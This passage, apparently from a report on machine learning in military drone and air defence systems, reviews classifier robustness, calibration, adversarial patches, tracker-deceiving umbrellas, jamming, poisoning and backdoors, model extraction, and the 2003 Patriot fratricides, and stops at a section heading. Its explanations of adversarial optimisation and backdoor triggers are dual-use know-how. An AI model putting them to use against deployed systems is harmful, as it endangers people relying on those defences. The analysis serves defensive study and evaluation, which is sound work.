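Adding artificial noise to existing recordings is an easy way to imitate weak echoes. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors for classification of Drones and Birds*, using 119 spectrograms from a public dataset: 44 of drones, 56 of birds and 19 of plain reflectors. They calculated a few features from each spectrogram, such as how evenly the energy spread over time and frequency, instead of giving a neural network the whole image. They then used these features to train a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

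The support vector machine and the random forest both reached 91.6 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. With simulated noise ten times as powerful as the signal, accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent for the support vector machine and 83.1 per cent for the random forest. Simulated jitter in the radar's oscillator reduced accuracy less, to 90.8 and 88.2 per cent respectively at worst.

The gradual decline is encouraging, and Mustafa and colleagues argue that physically meaningful features suit cases with little data. But they appear to have trained and tested at the same noise level each time. This shows how much useful information survives the noise, but not how well a classifier trained on clear echoes would work on noisy ones, which is the usual problem in the field. The gap between the two methods in heavy noise is also only five or six recordings, and the researchers chose their best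 five features partly by how well they worked on this same dataset.

The dataset's drone recordings were also on average more than four times as long as its bird recordings, so a classifier could have used duration as a sign of a drone. Mustafa and colleagues noticed this and cut the recordings to a standard length. The correction may be incomplete, because recordings shorter than that length still have fewer time steps, which tends to lower the spread of energy over time, one of the most influential features.

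*Classification of Flying Drones Using Millimeter-Wave Radar* (Larrat and Sales, 2025) reports far better results in noise. Larrat and Sales used recordings of two DJI drones and a mechanical bird, and added four kinds of disturbance: steady random noise, sudden impulses, overlapping reflections, and Pareto noise, which contains rare but very large spikes. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen example of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen example of another. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

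Under steady noise, three common kinds of network scored about 0.5. A transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a signal against one another, scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Larrat and Sales then built a "multimodal" version that received the signal's strength and phase and two statistics describing the shape of its distribution, all from the same radar. It scored 1 for every class under overlapping reflections and nearly as high under the other disturbances, of which Pareto noise was the hardest.

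Perfect separation is hard to trust in noise this heavy, since the settings for steady noise made its spread ten times that of the signal. The paper describes no test on a held-out drone type or site, and if pieces of the same recording were in both the training and test sets, the network could have learned to recognise the recordings instead of the drones. The drones were hovering, and the data included no real birds. The study is reasonable evidence that the transformer beats the other networks on this dataset, but it doesn't estimate how well the transformer would detect a new drone among birds.

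### Training on simulated drones

If real recordings are scarce, developers can simulate them. White and colleagues tested how well this works by replacing the real training images of the two large drones with synthetic ones. They kept the real training images of the birds and the Mini, and used only real images for testing.

Their simulator treated each rotor blade as a thin rotating wire and calculated its echo. The first simulations showed up to ten pairs of rotor lines, while the real drones usually showed three to five at short range. The researchers weakened the lines to match and added real background noise. In the most realistic version, they used rotor speeds logged during the real flights. In the crudest, all four rotors turned at one constant speed. They trained each network nine times and averaged the results.

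| Training images of the large drones | Overall accuracy | Drones missed | Birds reported as drones | Large drones recognised | Mini recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.7% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, logged rotor speeds | 86.6% | 19.9% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| Synthetic, one constant speed | 84.4% | 25.7% | 5.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |

Training the network on simulated data avoided months of flying, but missed drones rose by two-thirds. The overall score fell only from 89.7 to 86.6 per cent, largely because false alarms also fell. White and colleagues think the network overfitted to the shape of the simulated rotor lines and so had trouble with real ones. At long range, real rotor lines fade in and out, whereas the simulated lines always stayed visible.

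The 86.6 per cent is also close to a best case for this method, because the simulation copied the routes and rotor speeds of actual flights by the same drones that appeared in the test. Developers would not have such logs for a new enemy drone unless someone captured one in working order and flew it. Without the logs, they have to guess the rotor speeds, and the constant-speed row may be a better guide to accuracy.

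There is some evidence on the other side. Ahmad and colleagues ran three classifiers on a recording of an Inspire 2, and the one trained only on synthetic data recognised the drone reasonably well, though this was a single recording of a large quadcopter. White and colleagues expect a mixture of real and synthetic data to work better than a small real set alone, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

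### Objects that belong to no class

A network trained only on birds and drones divides its score between those two classes, even when the object is neither, like the ventilation fan mentioned earlier. The score measures how strongly the network favours one class over the other, not whether the object belongs to either. If the fan's regular lines produce raw outputs of 4.0 for "drone" and 1.0 for "bird", the drone score is 0.95, the same as for a real drone with those outputs.

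A network can misclassify unfamiliar drones for the same reason. In Atkinson and colleagues' trial, falcons chased the RoboCrow, a small fixed-wing drone built to look like a bird. A network whose only examples of drones are quadcopters might well classify the RoboCrow as a bird.

Developers can add a class for other objects, as in the dataset with reflectors. This helps with objects similar to the examples in that class, but nobody can collect examples of everything. Developers can also use separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these have problems too.

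Broader labels can also reduce errors on unfamiliar drones. Dale trained networks on nine drone models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of drones found with the share of reports that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The networks scored 0.97 at telling fixed-wing drones from rotary-wing ones, but only 0.67 at naming the model. They would have to give a tenth model one of the nine existing names, which would be wrong, but they could still correctly label it as rotary-wing. For a crew choosing a weapon, a reliable broad label is probably more useful than a precise one that is often wrong.

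### What a score of 0.9 is worth

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Testers can check this by sorting results into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |average score − share correct|.

Suppose a classifier gives 200 tracks a drone score of about 0.9, and 120 of them turn out to be drones. If the scores were calibrated, about 90 per cent of the tracks would be drones, but only 60 per cent are, a gap of 30 points. The classifier may still generally rank drones above birds, so good accuracy or a good AUC doesn't show that its scores are calibrated.

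One cause of such gaps is easy to calculate. White and colleagues trained on almost equal numbers of bird and drone images, which is a sensible way to teach a network both classes. Scores from such a network, even if perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, assume that half of all objects are drones. At a real site the correction is:

odds at the site = odds from the score × (drones per harmless object at the site ÷ drones per harmless object in training).

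Suppose a network is trained on equal numbers of drones and other objects, but only one track in 1,000 at the site is a drone. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training but 9 to 999 at the site, a probability of about 0.9 per cent. A score of 0.99 corresponds to about 9 per cent at the site, and 0.999 to 50 per cent. The scores can mislead even if the network makes no new kind of mistake, because they still reflect the mix of objects in training.

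Training can also make a network overconfident, because it rewards the network for pushing the scores of correct answers towards 1, and the network may keep doing so after it has stopped getting more answers right. Developers often correct this by dividing the raw numbers by a constant, called a temperature, before calculating the scores. A temperature of 2 would lower the drone score of 0.83 in the earlier softmax example to 0.69. In a two-class network, the tracks stay in the same order, so no more drones rank above birds than before. Developers choose the temperature on known data, and it can be wrong when conditions next change.

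If a network has only two classes, drone and bird, a faint drone may appear on the screen as a confident bird identification. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, drone scores fell as echoes weakened. This looks like proper caution, but in a two-class network a drone score of 0.1 is also a bird score of 0.9. White and colleagues' networks tended to label difficult cases as birds, especially after training on synthetic data. An operator needs to know whether a low drone score means good evidence of a bird or hardly any evidence, and the two scores can't show the difference.

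### Retraining during a war

The direct remedy for distribution shift is to collect examples of the new conditions and retrain the model on them. New recordings of jet-powered drones, for example, could be used to train a classifier to recognise attack drones without propellers. As in the snow example, retraining helps only if the sensor can still detect the drone.

Retraining a model to recognise new drones can also make it worse at recognising older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same internal numbers for every class, and training changes them to reduce errors on the examples provided. If those examples are mainly of new drones, training may not correct changes that increase errors on older ones. To reduce this risk, developers usually mix old examples with the new ones, so they have to keep the old data and the training takes longer.

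In the synthetic-data experiment, only the images of the large drones changed, yet recognition of the Mini fell from 73.3 to 67.3 per cent with the best simulation. White and colleagues compared separately trained networks, so this isn't forgetting in the strict sense, but it shows that new data for one drone can make a classifier worse at recognising another whose data hasn't changed. Testing only the drones with new data would have missed this decline.

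The alert threshold may need to change as well. If a retrained network tends to give higher scores, a threshold of 0.9 that used to produce three false alarms an hour may produce ten, even though the network ranks tracks better than before. A crew used to the old version would have to relearn what the scores mean.

A practical way to check a new classifier before sending it to the field is to run it on recordings of old flights. Thales can do this for its Gamekeeper radar, as Ahmad and colleagues describe, because it has a full digital copy of the radar's processing chain and can store the raw signal from each receiver element. To catch forgetting, engineers have to compare results for each drone type and site, since the average can rise while results for one type get worse. Because the recordings only cover past conditions, a new version can pass every replay and still fail on a drone that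 appears later.

Time is the hardest constraint on keeping a classifier up to date. RUSI found that uncrewed systems in Ukraine needed changes about every six weeks, which gives a rough idea of the pace. Suppose it takes two weeks to record and label enough examples of a new variant, a few days to train the classifier, a week to test it and several days to install it, for a total of four weeks. If the variant changes again after six weeks, the classifier is up to date for only two weeks in six. Skipping the testing would raise that to three, and the pressure to do so would be strong in a war. Each new version may also need renewed approval.

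That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the six-week figure concerned electronic warfare. A new radio or frequency can defeat a jammer without changing the drone's radar echo or appearance, in which case a radar or camera classifier needs no update. A new engine, wing or rotor is more likely to require one. Crews would benefit from knowing which changes affect which sensor, so that developers don't risk retraining a working model because of a change that doesn't affect its input.

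## Deliberate deception and tampering

An opponent can also cause errors deliberately, using methods that depend on what they have access to. An opponent near a sensor can change the scene in front of it, and one with a transmitter can interfere with its signals. Corrupting training data or software usually requires access to a supplier or a network, and copying a model from a drone requires capturing the drone. Some of these methods exploit machine learning, while others would work against any sensor and its human operator.

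| What the opponent reaches | Method | What it can deceive | Most realistic public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Decoys, camouflage, saturation | People, written rules and learned models | Combat |
| The scene | Adversarial patterns | Learned models | Tests staged outdoors |
| Signals | Jamming, false navigation signals | Receivers, whatever software follows them | Combat |
| Training data and software supply | Poisoning | Learned models | Digital experiments |
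| Captured hardware | Copying a model | Nothing directly, but it helps to prepare other attacks | Laboratory work |

### Decoys, camouflage and saturation

Decoys, which imitate targets, and camouflage, which hides them, are much older than machine learning and are common in the war in Ukraine. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera drones alongside its Shaheds so that defenders spend time and ammunition on them. CSIS lists inflatable tanks among the things that confuse recognition software, and they can also confuse a pilot watching the same video.

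Better software can help distinguish decoys from real targets only if the sensor records some difference between them. A trained classifier may then use a small difference more consistently than a tired operator would. In a hypothetical raid of 40 armed drones and 60 decoys, the defenders have 70 interceptors that never miss. If they can't tell the drones apart and fire at 70 of them at random, 12 armed drones get through on average. If a classifier rejects 48 decoys and wrongly rejects 2 armed drones, the defenders can fire at the other 50, and only 2 armed drones get through.

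An opponent who learns what the classifier relies on can reverse this advantage. If they make half the armed drones resemble decoys, the classifier may label 20 of them as decoys. Defenders who trust it will then hold their fire and let those 20 through, which is worse than having no classifier.

Camouflage removes information from the picture. A net that breaks up a vehicle's outline makes the vehicle harder for both people and models to detect, although a model trained without pictures of nets may do worse than a person.

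Saturation means sending more objects than the defenders can deal with. A crew that needs 30 seconds for each engagement can complete 10 in five minutes. If 25 drones arrive in that time, 15 get through even if every label is correct. In late November 2026, Ukraine faced about 160 jet-powered drones a day. Faster classification helps only if identification, rather than waiting for the gun, is what slows the crew down.

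### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example can leave the object plainly visible to a person, because it exploits the way a particular model uses the picture. In general terms, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to size of δ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, while the attacker raises it by adjusting only the input. The limit ε keeps the change small, because without it the attacker could erase the object from the picture. For a printed patch, the limit applies to area, so the attacker may change anything inside the patch but nothing outside it.

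The formula describes a single input, but a camera on a drone takes thousands of pictures of the same object, and a printed pattern has to work in most of them. With the camera in the earlier Shahed example, a sheet one metre across would be about 22 pixels wide at 50 m and fewer than 6 at 200 m, too few to preserve a detailed pattern. From 60 degrees to one side, the sheet looks half as wide. Printing alters the pattern's colours, and glare and shade alter them further.

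Researchers therefore look for patterns that work well on average across many simulated views. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) credits this approach with helping such attacks keep working when conditions change. The patterns may still fail in views that nobody simulated.

### Patterns tested from the air

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested adversarial patches as camouflage for parked aircraft (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*). They had full access to the detector and pasted the patches digitally onto aeroplanes in 850 aerial test images. Covering part of an aircraft with any pattern hides it to some extent, so they also tested random noise of the same size for comparison. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections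 that are correct.

| Patch | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the most impressive result, since noise of that size hardly affected the detector. Shrinking the large pattern to the size of the small one cut its advantage over noise from 47 points to about 24. The researchers never printed a patch, though they expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

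An outdoor test in the Californian desert gives reason to doubt that printed patterns will fool software that detects objects in drone footage. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep from a drone in 22 videos, mostly from about 120 m up. They fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others along its route, then ran four versions of a common detector on the footage. They found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended, although patterns added digitally to pictures of the same desert did work.

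The printed patterns triggered false reports in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone had not ruined them. The researchers suspect that a change in scale was responsible. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size completely removed its effect. Only a few of the patterns had been designed to withstand changes in scale, and those did no better than the others.

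They conclude that such attacks are not a serious threat to detection from above, at least with the models and methods of the time. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one vehicle, one site and one method of attack, and they acknowledge that their tests were not comprehensive. The example frames in their paper also come from a version of the detector that scored only 5 per cent average precision on its own unaltered test images, so an attack had little performance to degrade.

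For an air defender, the more important digital result is that the larger pattern caused a great many false alarms but hid very few vehicles. It cut the average precision of the best-suited version of the detector, which had trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle in a desert, from 71 to 2 per cent. The average share of vehicles that version found fell only from 77 to 73 per cent.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much more success at shorter range. Their outdoor footage shows three cars with printed patterns, filmed from about 40 m above a street and from a drone 60 m above a car park. A pattern on the roof cut the detector's average confidence in a car on the street to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value, even when the car was moving. The abstract gives only this range. In the car park, confidence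 fell to 21 per cent in the attacker's best case and to 75 per cent in the worst.

Patterns placed around the car were more effective than a pattern on the roof in digital tests, but less effective on the street. Digitally, they reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the roof pattern. On the street, they reduced it by 57 and 25 per cent. A defender who tests a detector only with digital patterns could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

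Lower confidence causes a missed target only if the score falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector misses a car that normally scores 0.9 if its score falls to 34 per cent of normal (0.31), but still reports it at 75 per cent (0.68). Part of the effect probably comes from covering the roof, since a random pattern there cut average precision in the digital test from 56 to 20 per cent. Simulated bad weather cut it to 34 per cent with no pattern.

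Woo and Lee credit their outdoor figures to an earlier publication, so those figures may not be independent of older trials such as the one in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which also tested ways to hide cars at a chosen place from an aerial detector.

Height seems the most likely reason the street test worked and the desert test failed, but the detectors and methods of attack also differed. All these tests also assumed that nobody was looking for patches. In a digital test, *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that patches were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. A bright pattern can also attract a person's attention, so such camouflage is most useful where software discards most pictures before anyone sees them.

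### Misleading a drone that follows a target

A drone that follows a person usually estimates distance from the size of the box its tracker draws around them. If the box shrinks, the software registers the person as moving away and the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, exploited this with patterned umbrellas that made the box shrink.

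The researchers staged ten outdoor flights with each of three commercial drones, without knowing which AI models the drones used. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 m away, came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. The two lighter drones normally follow at about 2 m. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Ten flights per drone give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent.

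The researchers also report success rates of up to 100 per cent when they had full knowledge of the tracker. In those trials, an experimenter carried the drone by hand, and some trials began at less than the 9 m distance that counted as success. The flights with commercial drones are therefore better evidence.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person. In a digital test against known trackers, an ordinary photograph of the person being followed had an average success rate of 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the best computed patterns. The patterns may therefore work partly as ordinary decoys, by showing the tracker a smaller person to follow.

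The military implications depend on what the drone is for. Drawing a reconnaissance drone closer, when it would otherwise keep its distance from a vehicle, could bring it within range of a net or a rifle. Doing the same to a drone that is meant to hit the vehicle would not protect it. The defender would have to move the tracker's box off the vehicle, as seems to have happened by chance in the Lancet video. The umbrella trials did not test that.

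Some experimental drones also learn how to steer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and learns which action to take for each camera image. An attacker who alters the image can cause a wrong turn, which changes what the drone sees next and can lead to further errors. In most published attacks on such drones, researchers edited the camera image inside a simulator. No case from combat is public. This evidence also has limited relevance to the Ukrainian guidance modules described earlier, whose makers describe detecting and tracking objects, not learned steering.

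### Jamming, false positions and radar deception

Jamming and false navigation signals act on receivers, before any classifier gets its input. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use them routinely, so the evidence that they work comes from combat.

A jammer has an advantage over a radar, whose pulse has to travel to the target and back while the jammer's noise travels only one way. If the target itself carries the jammer, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the noise with the square. This gives

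echo ÷ noise from the jammer ∝ 1 ÷ distance².

When the target has closed to half its original distance, the ratio of its echo to the noise is four times as high, and eventually the radar can detect the target. This holds for any radar, but an echo strong enough to detect may still be too noisy for a learned classifier to identify. In Mustafa and colleagues' digital test, for example, both classifiers lost accuracy under simulated noise.

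A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals, so false signals can give it a wrong position. This error does not involve a learned model, but it can cause other errors. If a reconnaissance drone's calculated position is wrong by 2 km, it may report every vehicle in the wrong place. The drone may also appear outside the corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, and an air defence crew who followed their procedures correctly could then shoot it down.

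An opponent sending false GPS signals could also unintentionally corrupt the data used for later training. In their trials, Ahmad and colleagues used a drone's GPS to find its radar track. If a team near the front did the same, false signals could lead them to label the wrong track as a drone.

Radar deception can fool the tracker as well as the classifier. An opponent can send delayed copies of a radar's own pulses back to it, which appear on the screen as aircraft that don't exist. Conventional tracking software and human operators are as vulnerable to this as a learned model.

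Attacks on radar classifiers are harder to carry out. Most published ones alter a finished radar image or spectrogram inside a computer, but in the field the opponent controls only the echo. The radar calculates each point of a spectrogram from many pulses, so an outsider can't adjust chosen points one at a time. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues assume that an attacker would have to change the object itself to deceive a radar that images the ground. There is no public case of anyone doing this to the classifier of a fielded air defence radar.

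### Poisoned data and software

A backdoor is the hardest kind of poisoning to detect. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small mark, to some of the training examples. The model learns to give a particular answer when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, considers it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, for example, a test with 10,000 ordinary inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it, so a model with that trigger can pass with excellent accuracy.

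An attacker may reach the model through a supplier, because developers seldom train one from scratch. The detectors in the desert and street tests were both first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A corrupted public dataset or ready-made model could put the same backdoor into many products. An intruder could also tamper with conventional software by changing a written rule, such as the speed at which a track counts as a threat. Engineers can find that change by comparing the program with the approved version. Comparing model files won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when they approved it.

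Retraining a model on combat recordings lets the opponent influence it without breaking into any system, because the opponent decides how its drones look and fly and so partly controls what the recordings contain. The National Academies committee treats this as an unavoidable trade-off, since recent operational data keeps a model up to date but includes whatever the opponent chose to show.

Dozens of Ukrainian companies reportedly train on shared interception videos. If somebody altered the labels in those videos, many interceptors could develop the same blind spot. Comparing two companies' models might not reveal it, because both would make the same mistake. Sharing also helps small companies, which could hardly collect thousands of interceptions by themselves.

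No confirmed poisoning of a fielded military model or a shared combat dataset is public. This is weak evidence of safety, because a model with an untriggered backdoor appears to work normally, and careless labelling can cause the same errors as sabotage. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps staff college paper, Strom (2021) compared poisoning with adversarial examples, but only on simulated data.

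An attacker who has broken into a network may also have better options than poisoning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that, for an attacker with access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Hartnett and colleagues similarly argue that an intruder who could alter pictures on a defender's network could probably do far more damage in other ways. Poisoning is therefore most attractive to someone who can reach a supplier or a dataset but not the system in use.

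### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that comes down behind enemy lines may still have its AI model on board. Some drones carry ordinary commercial computers, such as the Raspberry Pi in the Zirka interceptor. Xie and colleagues think that attackers could buy or capture a drone and recover its model, given recent progress in reverse engineering, but they did not do this with the three commercial drones. No public account shows either side in Ukraine extracting a model from a captured drone and using it to plan a deception.

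An opponent who has a copy of the model can test decoys, paint and flight paths in private until they find something it misclassifies. They can also approximate a model without capturing it, by submitting many inputs and recording the outputs. This is easier with an online service than with a drone in flight, whose outputs the opponent can't see. The risk from captured hardware predates machine learning, since a conventional drone can also reveal its radio protocols and programmed rules.

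Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much such knowledge helps by attacking a simple image classifier that was normally right 73 per cent of the time. The test was digital and used a standard set of very small pictures.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
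| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret gave little protection against the RAND attack, because an attack prepared on a substitute model worked almost as well. Xie and colleagues found the opposite with trackers. Their best patterns had an average success rate of 54 per cent against the tracker they were made for, but only 4 per cent against other trackers. The simpler patterns, including the human-like one, reached 13 per cent. The RAND attack could alter whole pictures, whereas the umbrella patterns could change only part of a scene and had to keep working as the scene changed. A captured model is therefore probably much more useful for physical attacks than RAND's table suggests. It becomes less useful when the maker replaces the model, which Helsing does every two weeks.

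### Hinton's case that the threat is real but hard to carry out

Hinton (2023), in *Adversarial AI*, an analysis for CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, asked how worried armed forces should be. Patrick Hinton is a British artillery officer who has worked with ground-based air defence and remotely piloted aircraft. He begins with an imagined squadron of enemy jets that carry coloured patches. Software fails to flag them, so no analyst sees them. He then argues that this would be very difficult to achieve. His argument can be set out in five premises:

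1. Small changes to an input can make a model err, and a specialised attack can overcome any defence.
2. Most research on adversarial camouflage has used still images with patterns pasted on, not real objects.
3. In the field, changes of angle, distance and background weaken the effect, so it suits parked objects better than moving ones.
4. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to build a substitute, and making a new pattern for every target and model costs too much unless the target is very valuable.
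5. Well-designed models and suitable processing of the input remove most of the remaining effect.

He concludes that there is still time to deal with the threat, but that developers and armed forces are paying too little attention to it.

Later work supports the claim that models can be fooled. The claim that researchers mostly pasted patterns onto still images was fair in 2023. Hinton adds that the researchers admit this, which closely fits the TNO study. The umbrella flights and the street test have since made the claim about still images less true, but they involved cars and consumer drones. Nobody has publicly shown a patched military aircraft evading a fielded detector.

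The premise about changing conditions needs more revision. Hinton refers to models that failed in a desert, which is probably the Jeep test. If so, his wording is slightly misleading, because the main finding of that test was that the attack failed. He also cites an experiment in which a model still recognised a vehicle with adversarial camouflage every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. He cites a conclusion that patches would have to be the size of football fields as well. Both probably come from RAND's work.

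A pattern the size of a football field makes sense for satellite images. Hartnett and colleagues made one pattern 320 pixels wide for images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so at true scale it would be 96 m across. But the necessary size depends on the distance and the camera, so this figure doesn't apply to a drone at low altitude. From 40 m up, a pattern that fitted on a car roof sharply reduced the detector's confidence.

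Movement also seems less of an obstacle than Hinton thought. The umbrellas worked for people whom drones were following, although he gives a person as an example of something hard to disguise because it moves. On the street, the roof pattern worked nearly as well on moving cars as on parked ones.

An attack that allows only one detection every 3.3 seconds could spoil an interception while hardly disturbing surveillance. A truck at 60 km/h covers 55 m in that time, and a surveillance drone can easily find it again. An interceptor that meets a Shahed head-on may have only six seconds between the first sighting and impact, so it would get one or two detections. The 3.3-second figure comes from a ground vehicle and may not apply to aircraft.

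The evidence is mixed on how much an attacker needs to know about the model. RAND's digital test suggests that little knowledge is enough, while the poor transfer between trackers suggests that knowledge matters a great deal. Captured drones make that knowledge easier to obtain. Preparing a pattern takes little computing power, since TNO needed about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. It is probably harder to find out whether the pattern works on the opponent's real system, and an attacker who can't test it may have to risk an aircraft without knowing.

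Zhang and colleagues at RAND strengthen Hinton's case by pointing out that attackers often have cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide something. A net, for example, also works against a model the attacker has never studied. TNO's researchers reply that large objects such as aircraft are hard to cover quickly with nets. If they are right, hiding parked jets, as in Hinton's example, is one of the better uses for an adversarial patch, provided the drone or satellite isn't too far away.

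His confidence in good design is the hardest premise to assess, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that a specialised attack can beat any defence. The National Academies committee found that defences prepared for known attacks don't work against new ones. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to solve this problem. Hinton describes its aim as broad defences that would work against many kinds of attack. This aim shows that DARPA considered the earlier defences too narrow, but not that GARD produced better ones.

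DARPA has since turned to testing complete systems. Its *SABER* program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a team that acts as an opponent and attacks AI-enabled ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. In February 2026, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for part of the work.

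The programme's description partly supports Hinton, since it states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. But DARPA also writes that armed forces have little ability to assess their deployed systems, and concludes that the risks are largely unknown. Hinton's conclusion that the attacks are hard to carry out is a stronger claim. A successful attack might also stay secret, or the defenders might never notice the target they missed.

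According to DARPA, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks nobody has fully explored how an opponent could combine different attacks to cause real harm. Hinton's article considers adversarial patterns by themselves. A crew with a working video link can often correct a tracker that has slipped onto the wrong object, but if the opponent also jams the link, a pattern that misleads the tracker for only a few seconds may be enough.

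## Whether a human decision catches the machine's errors

The usual safeguard against a machine's mistakes, whether snow, an unfamiliar drone or an opponent caused them, is a person who decides whether to fire. The argument for relying on that person has four premises:

1. A person reviews each engagement.
2. The person has information that the machine lacks.
3. The person has time to use it.
4. The person will overrule the machine when it is wrong.

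Each premise can fail some of the time, and the failures multiply:

share of errors caught = share reviewed × share of those where the reviewer has useful information × share of those with enough time × share of those the reviewer overrules.

With invented success rates of 95, 70, 80 and 60 per cent at the four steps, the person catches 32 per cent of the errors. Someone who does fairly well at every step can therefore let about two-thirds of the errors through.

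The best-documented test of these premises is the US Army's use of Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the Army bought to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. Its computer classified targets by rules engineers had written, so its errors in 2003 were not failures of machine learning. But its crews, like crews using a learned classifier, had to decide quickly whether to believe the computer's label.

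### Three incidents in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen.

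The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. One was that the computer's criteria, which covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been limited to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

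IFF failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. If a power fault had disabled both modes, loading the codes would not have helped.

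The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture. Planners had also written the aircraft's return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew didn't know that theirs had failed.

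The next day an American F-16 pilot flying south of Najaf received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He took it for an enemy missile system and fired an anti-radiation missile. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, the missile damaged the radar of a US Patriot battery but injured no Americans.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it, and each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

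John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a different account of the launch in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado's loss, units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but once a launcher was ready, the system fired by itself. The ballistic missile was a false track caused by radio interference, so the interceptor's seeker found only White's jet at the expected position.

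The Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch. A reposted copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary more closely. In that version, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and soldiers had violated the procedure for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's account better. It is less clear whether the computers misidentified the jet as a missile or reported a missile where there was nothing. MIT Technology Review reported a hypothesis from Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, that would combine the two. He suggested that neighbouring Patriot radars picked up each other's signals, and that the computers matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft.

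### How often the shots were wrong

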